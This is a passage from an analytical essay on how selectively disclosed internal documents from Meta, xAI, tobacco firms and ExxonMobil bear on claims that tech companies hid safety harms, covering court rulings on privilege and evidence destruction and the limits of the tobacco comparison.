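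A bigger search can make a single alarming memo weaker evidence of deception. Suppose that 1,000 employees at each firm write about safety, and that one in 500 at an honest firm and one in 200 at a deceiving firm write an alarming memo. The honest firm will have about two such memos and the deceiving firm about five. A complete search will find at least one in 86% of honest firms and 99% of deceiving ones, so finding one raises the chance of deception only from 50% to about 53%. The number of alarming memos would be a better guide, but lawyers seldom tell the public how many documents they read to find the ones they quote.

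By this standard, the objections that Meta's child-safety staff wrote in 2024 are warning memos. They prove that Meta knew of a concern, but an honest company with a competent safety team would have produced similar ones. Mira Murati testified that Sam Altman misled her about a safety review. Such testimony is less common than warning memos, so it is stronger evidence about Altman's honesty, but she described a statement to a colleague, not to the public.

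People can also misunderstand what a famous memo was about. The Ford Pinto's fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions, and many people believe that Ford wrote a memo weighing the price of a safer Pinto against the value of its customers' lives. Gary Schwartz's *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) showed that Ford wrote the memo for federal regulators. It was about fuel leaks when cars roll over, and it covered vehicles across the industry.

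A trial reduces the selection problem because the defendant can submit documents too. Meta did so in New Mexico, though its exhibits did not always help its case. The judge cited one of them, a 2022 presentation called "Late Night Use", for the figure that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a week showed signs of problematic use.

### What never reaches the public

Selective disclosure can also protect a company. Suppose there were 100 deceiving firms and 100 honest ones, and the deceiving firms hid half of their warning memos, so that a memo turned up in 45 of them and in 60 of the honest firms. Finding a memo would lower the chance of deception to 43%, because a careful liar would probably have hidden it. Finding none would raise the chance to 58%. Real companies may not be that good at hiding things, but the example shows why a file without warning memos proves little unless outsiders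 know how complete it is.

Four Meta documents nearly stayed hidden because of a privilege dispute in the District of Columbia. Meta had handed them over in a consumer-protection suit, but demanded them back after the District's lawyers told it that they seemed to contain legal advice. The documents were messages from 2022 and 2023 in which Meta's researchers repeated advice from the company's lawyers. In the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* of October 2025, Judge Yvonne Williams wrote that the lawyers had told researchers to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. She wrote that the lawyers had also tried to block or redesign research into harm to teenagers' mental health.

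Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents under the crime-fraud exception to privilege. She found only probable cause, a low standard, and wrote that she was not deciding whether Meta had done anything wrong. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

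Two California judges examined the same four documents in January 2026 and reached the opposite conclusion from Williams. *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, two business groups, filed in support of Meta, quotes both rulings. The federal judge had sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider, and found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. The state judge held that lawyers may confidentially advise on what to study, how to describe the results and whether to publish them, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. In July 2026, the District's appeals court left Williams's ruling in place because it was not a clear and indisputable error (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), which is a much weaker endorsement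 than calling it correct.

The business groups argue that such advice is routine. Lawyers often warn employees not to present a guess as the company's conclusion or to write "this is negligence" in their notes. The brief cites a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. Asking an author to label an opinion as an opinion is sensible and makes the record more accurate. Blocking a study because the results might help the other side in court is harder to defend, since nobody then learns whether users are being hurt. The privilege may well cover both kinds of advice.

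A federal magistrate again refused to apply the exception in June 2026, but ordered Meta to produce more versions of a slide deck that its lawyers had wanted to change, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). This may be a good compromise, because the lawyers' messages stay private but a reader can compare the versions and see what disappeared. Another judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to bar all testimony from Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, about company lawyers pressing him to change his findings. She said she would not protect instructions from "a lawyer with a business hat on", the Daily Journal reported.

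Settlements can leave the question of deception unanswered. In August 2026, Meta settled during a federal trial before the jury could decide whether the company had hidden or played down harm to minors, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*.

Relevance rules can keep documents out of a lawsuit even when nobody is trying to hide them. In a case brought by Elon Musk's companies, a court refused a request for documents from Jan Leike, the former OpenAI safety leader and one of the company's best-known internal critics. The ruling was reasonable, as 9to5Mac reported, because the case was about Apple's use of ChatGPT, which Leike hadn't worked on.

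### Does exposure teach companies not to look?

A company that studies whether its product hurts people creates evidence that opponents can use against it, a risk that a competitor avoids by not running the study. Zuckerberg raised this problem with senior colleagues in September 2021, just after *The Wall Street Journal* reported Meta's internal research on Instagram and teenage girls, drawing on papers that Frances Haugen had copied. In an email that a court later unsealed, he asked whether Meta should stop researching mental-health harm to its users (Hughes and Swift, 2026, *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*).

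9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* describes Zuckerberg's email as a suggestion that Meta do less research, following the example of Apple, which didn't seem to study such things. The site calls the comparison bizarre. Apple doesn't run anything like Instagram, but Zuckerberg's complaint about incentives is reasonable, because newspapers rarely write about studies a company didn't do.

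The email fits more than one explanation. Zuckerberg may have wanted to avoid learning about harm that he would then have to fix. Or he may have thought that the research was sound but that reporters had distorted it. The email only raised a question, and Meta didn't stop the research entirely. The New Mexico judgment cites internal research on teenagers from August 2022 and June 2023. By then, though, lawyers were asking researchers to remove or limit some of their findings, according to the D.C. order.

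Nick Clegg answered publicly for Meta in October 2021, a month after he received Zuckerberg's email. In an interview quoted in the D.C. order, he denied that Meta commissions research and then deliberately brushes it "under the carpet" because it dislikes the implications. This doesn't strictly contradict the email, because Clegg was talking about research Meta had already commissioned. But a listener would hardly have guessed that Meta's chief executive had just raised the possibility of not starting new studies.

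A company can also keep its research but stop keeping records of its discussions. In August 2025, X and Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued OpenAI and Apple, alleging that the two had harmed competition by building ChatGPT into Apple's devices. In a February court brief, OpenAI (2026) accused xAI of "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence through self-deleting messages.

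OpenAI's main evidence is a sworn declaration from xAI's former chief financial officer, who worked there from April to July 2025. He says disappearing messages were the default way to communicate and that Musk set their exchanges to delete within a week. He believes Musk did this so nobody could preserve them. He also doesn't recall anyone telling him to keep documents for an earlier lawsuit between xAI and OpenAI that was then under way.

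According to OpenAI, xAI first refused to say whether its executives had used such tools, arguing that the question was irrelevant. It later denied using them for matters relevant to the case, saying it was not currently aware of any such messages. OpenAI called this a "non-denial denial", because nobody can be aware of a message that no longer exists. That is a good criticism of the answer, but it doesn't prove that xAI deleted anything it had a duty to keep.

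The accusation should be treated with caution. The former finance chief now works for OpenAI, xAI's opponent in the case. He says that more sensitive messages disappeared sooner. OpenAI's lawyers take "sensitive" to mean sensitive in litigation, but he may have meant commercially sensitive. Companies also use disappearing messages to protect themselves from hackers and leaks. AppleInsider's *xAI accused of destroying evidence in OpenAI Apple antitrust lawsuit* reports that OpenAI asked for an order against further use of these tools and for a neutral forensic inspector. MacTech's *Judge nixes Elon Musk’s attempt to keep his emails out of discovery* (2026) reports that a judge in June rejected xAI's attempt to keep Musk's Tesla and SpaceX emails out of discovery. That ruling did not decide whether xAI had destroyed evidence.

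The dispute is about competition, so it provides no direct evidence about Grok's safety. It is relevant because the same habit would leave few records of safety warnings. If the accusation is true, an outsider comparing xAI's files with Meta's could easily conclude that xAI had fewer internal doubts, when it had only kept fewer records of them.

The two episodes show that companies have an incentive to study their chatbots less, and that at least one chief executive openly considered acting on it, but they don't prove that companies now do less of this research. The law partly counters the incentive, because a company can be liable for a danger it should have known about, and a missing test can then be as damaging as a bad result. Courts can also make research less dependent on a company's goodwill. The New Mexico judge ordered Meta to keep giving qualified researchers access to data from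 its platforms, and put university oversight boards, not Meta, in charge of deciding who qualifies and which projects have merit. His order does not specify whether this data includes chatbot conversations.

### How far the tobacco comparison goes

Critics often compare technology companies with cigarette makers, whose internal papers are the best-known evidence of corporate deception. In 1963, Brown & Williamson's top lawyer wrote that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994, its chief executive and the heads of six other tobacco companies told Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. *The Cigarette Papers* (1996), by Stanton Glantz and colleagues, analyses Brown & Williamson's leaked files. The 1963 memo is strong evidence of deception because a senior person privately stated as fact what the company later denied in public.

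In 2006, federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the major cigarette companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public, and that their lawyers had helped to control research and keep it secret. The comparison with Meta's lawyers is most useful here, but Kessler ruled after a long trial, while Williams found only probable cause about four documents.

Research on oil companies suggests a way to reduce the selection problem. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications* (2017), Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes classified 187 ExxonMobil documents instead of quoting only the worst. About 80% of the internal papers acknowledged that people were causing climate change, compared with 12% of the company's newspaper advertisements on the subject. ExxonMobil rejected the study, and the available internal papers were also a selection. Even so, a consistent difference between a company's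 internal and public statements is much harder to dismiss than a few bad emails.

The comparison with tobacco fails in several ways. Cigarettes cause disease when used as intended, and the companies' scientists had strong evidence of this. Most chatbot users come to no obvious harm, and how often chatbots cause serious harm is still in dispute. Chatbots also change quickly, so a warning about one version may not apply to the version someone uses a few months later. A cigarette company that denied the danger for 30 years had ample time to correct an honest mistake, but ChatGPT has existed for only four years.

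The companies have also behaved differently in public from cigarette makers, who spent decades denying the main danger of their product. OpenAI published its estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. These admissions weaken the comparison with tobacco, but they don't rule out deception, because a company can disclose one risk and hide another.

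Historians of tobacco also have far more documents to read because of the Minnesota settlement, so they can check whether a shocking memo was typical and trace what happened after it was sent. Outsiders studying chatbot companies have mostly excerpts that a reporter or an opposing lawyer chose, and they often can't see the replies.
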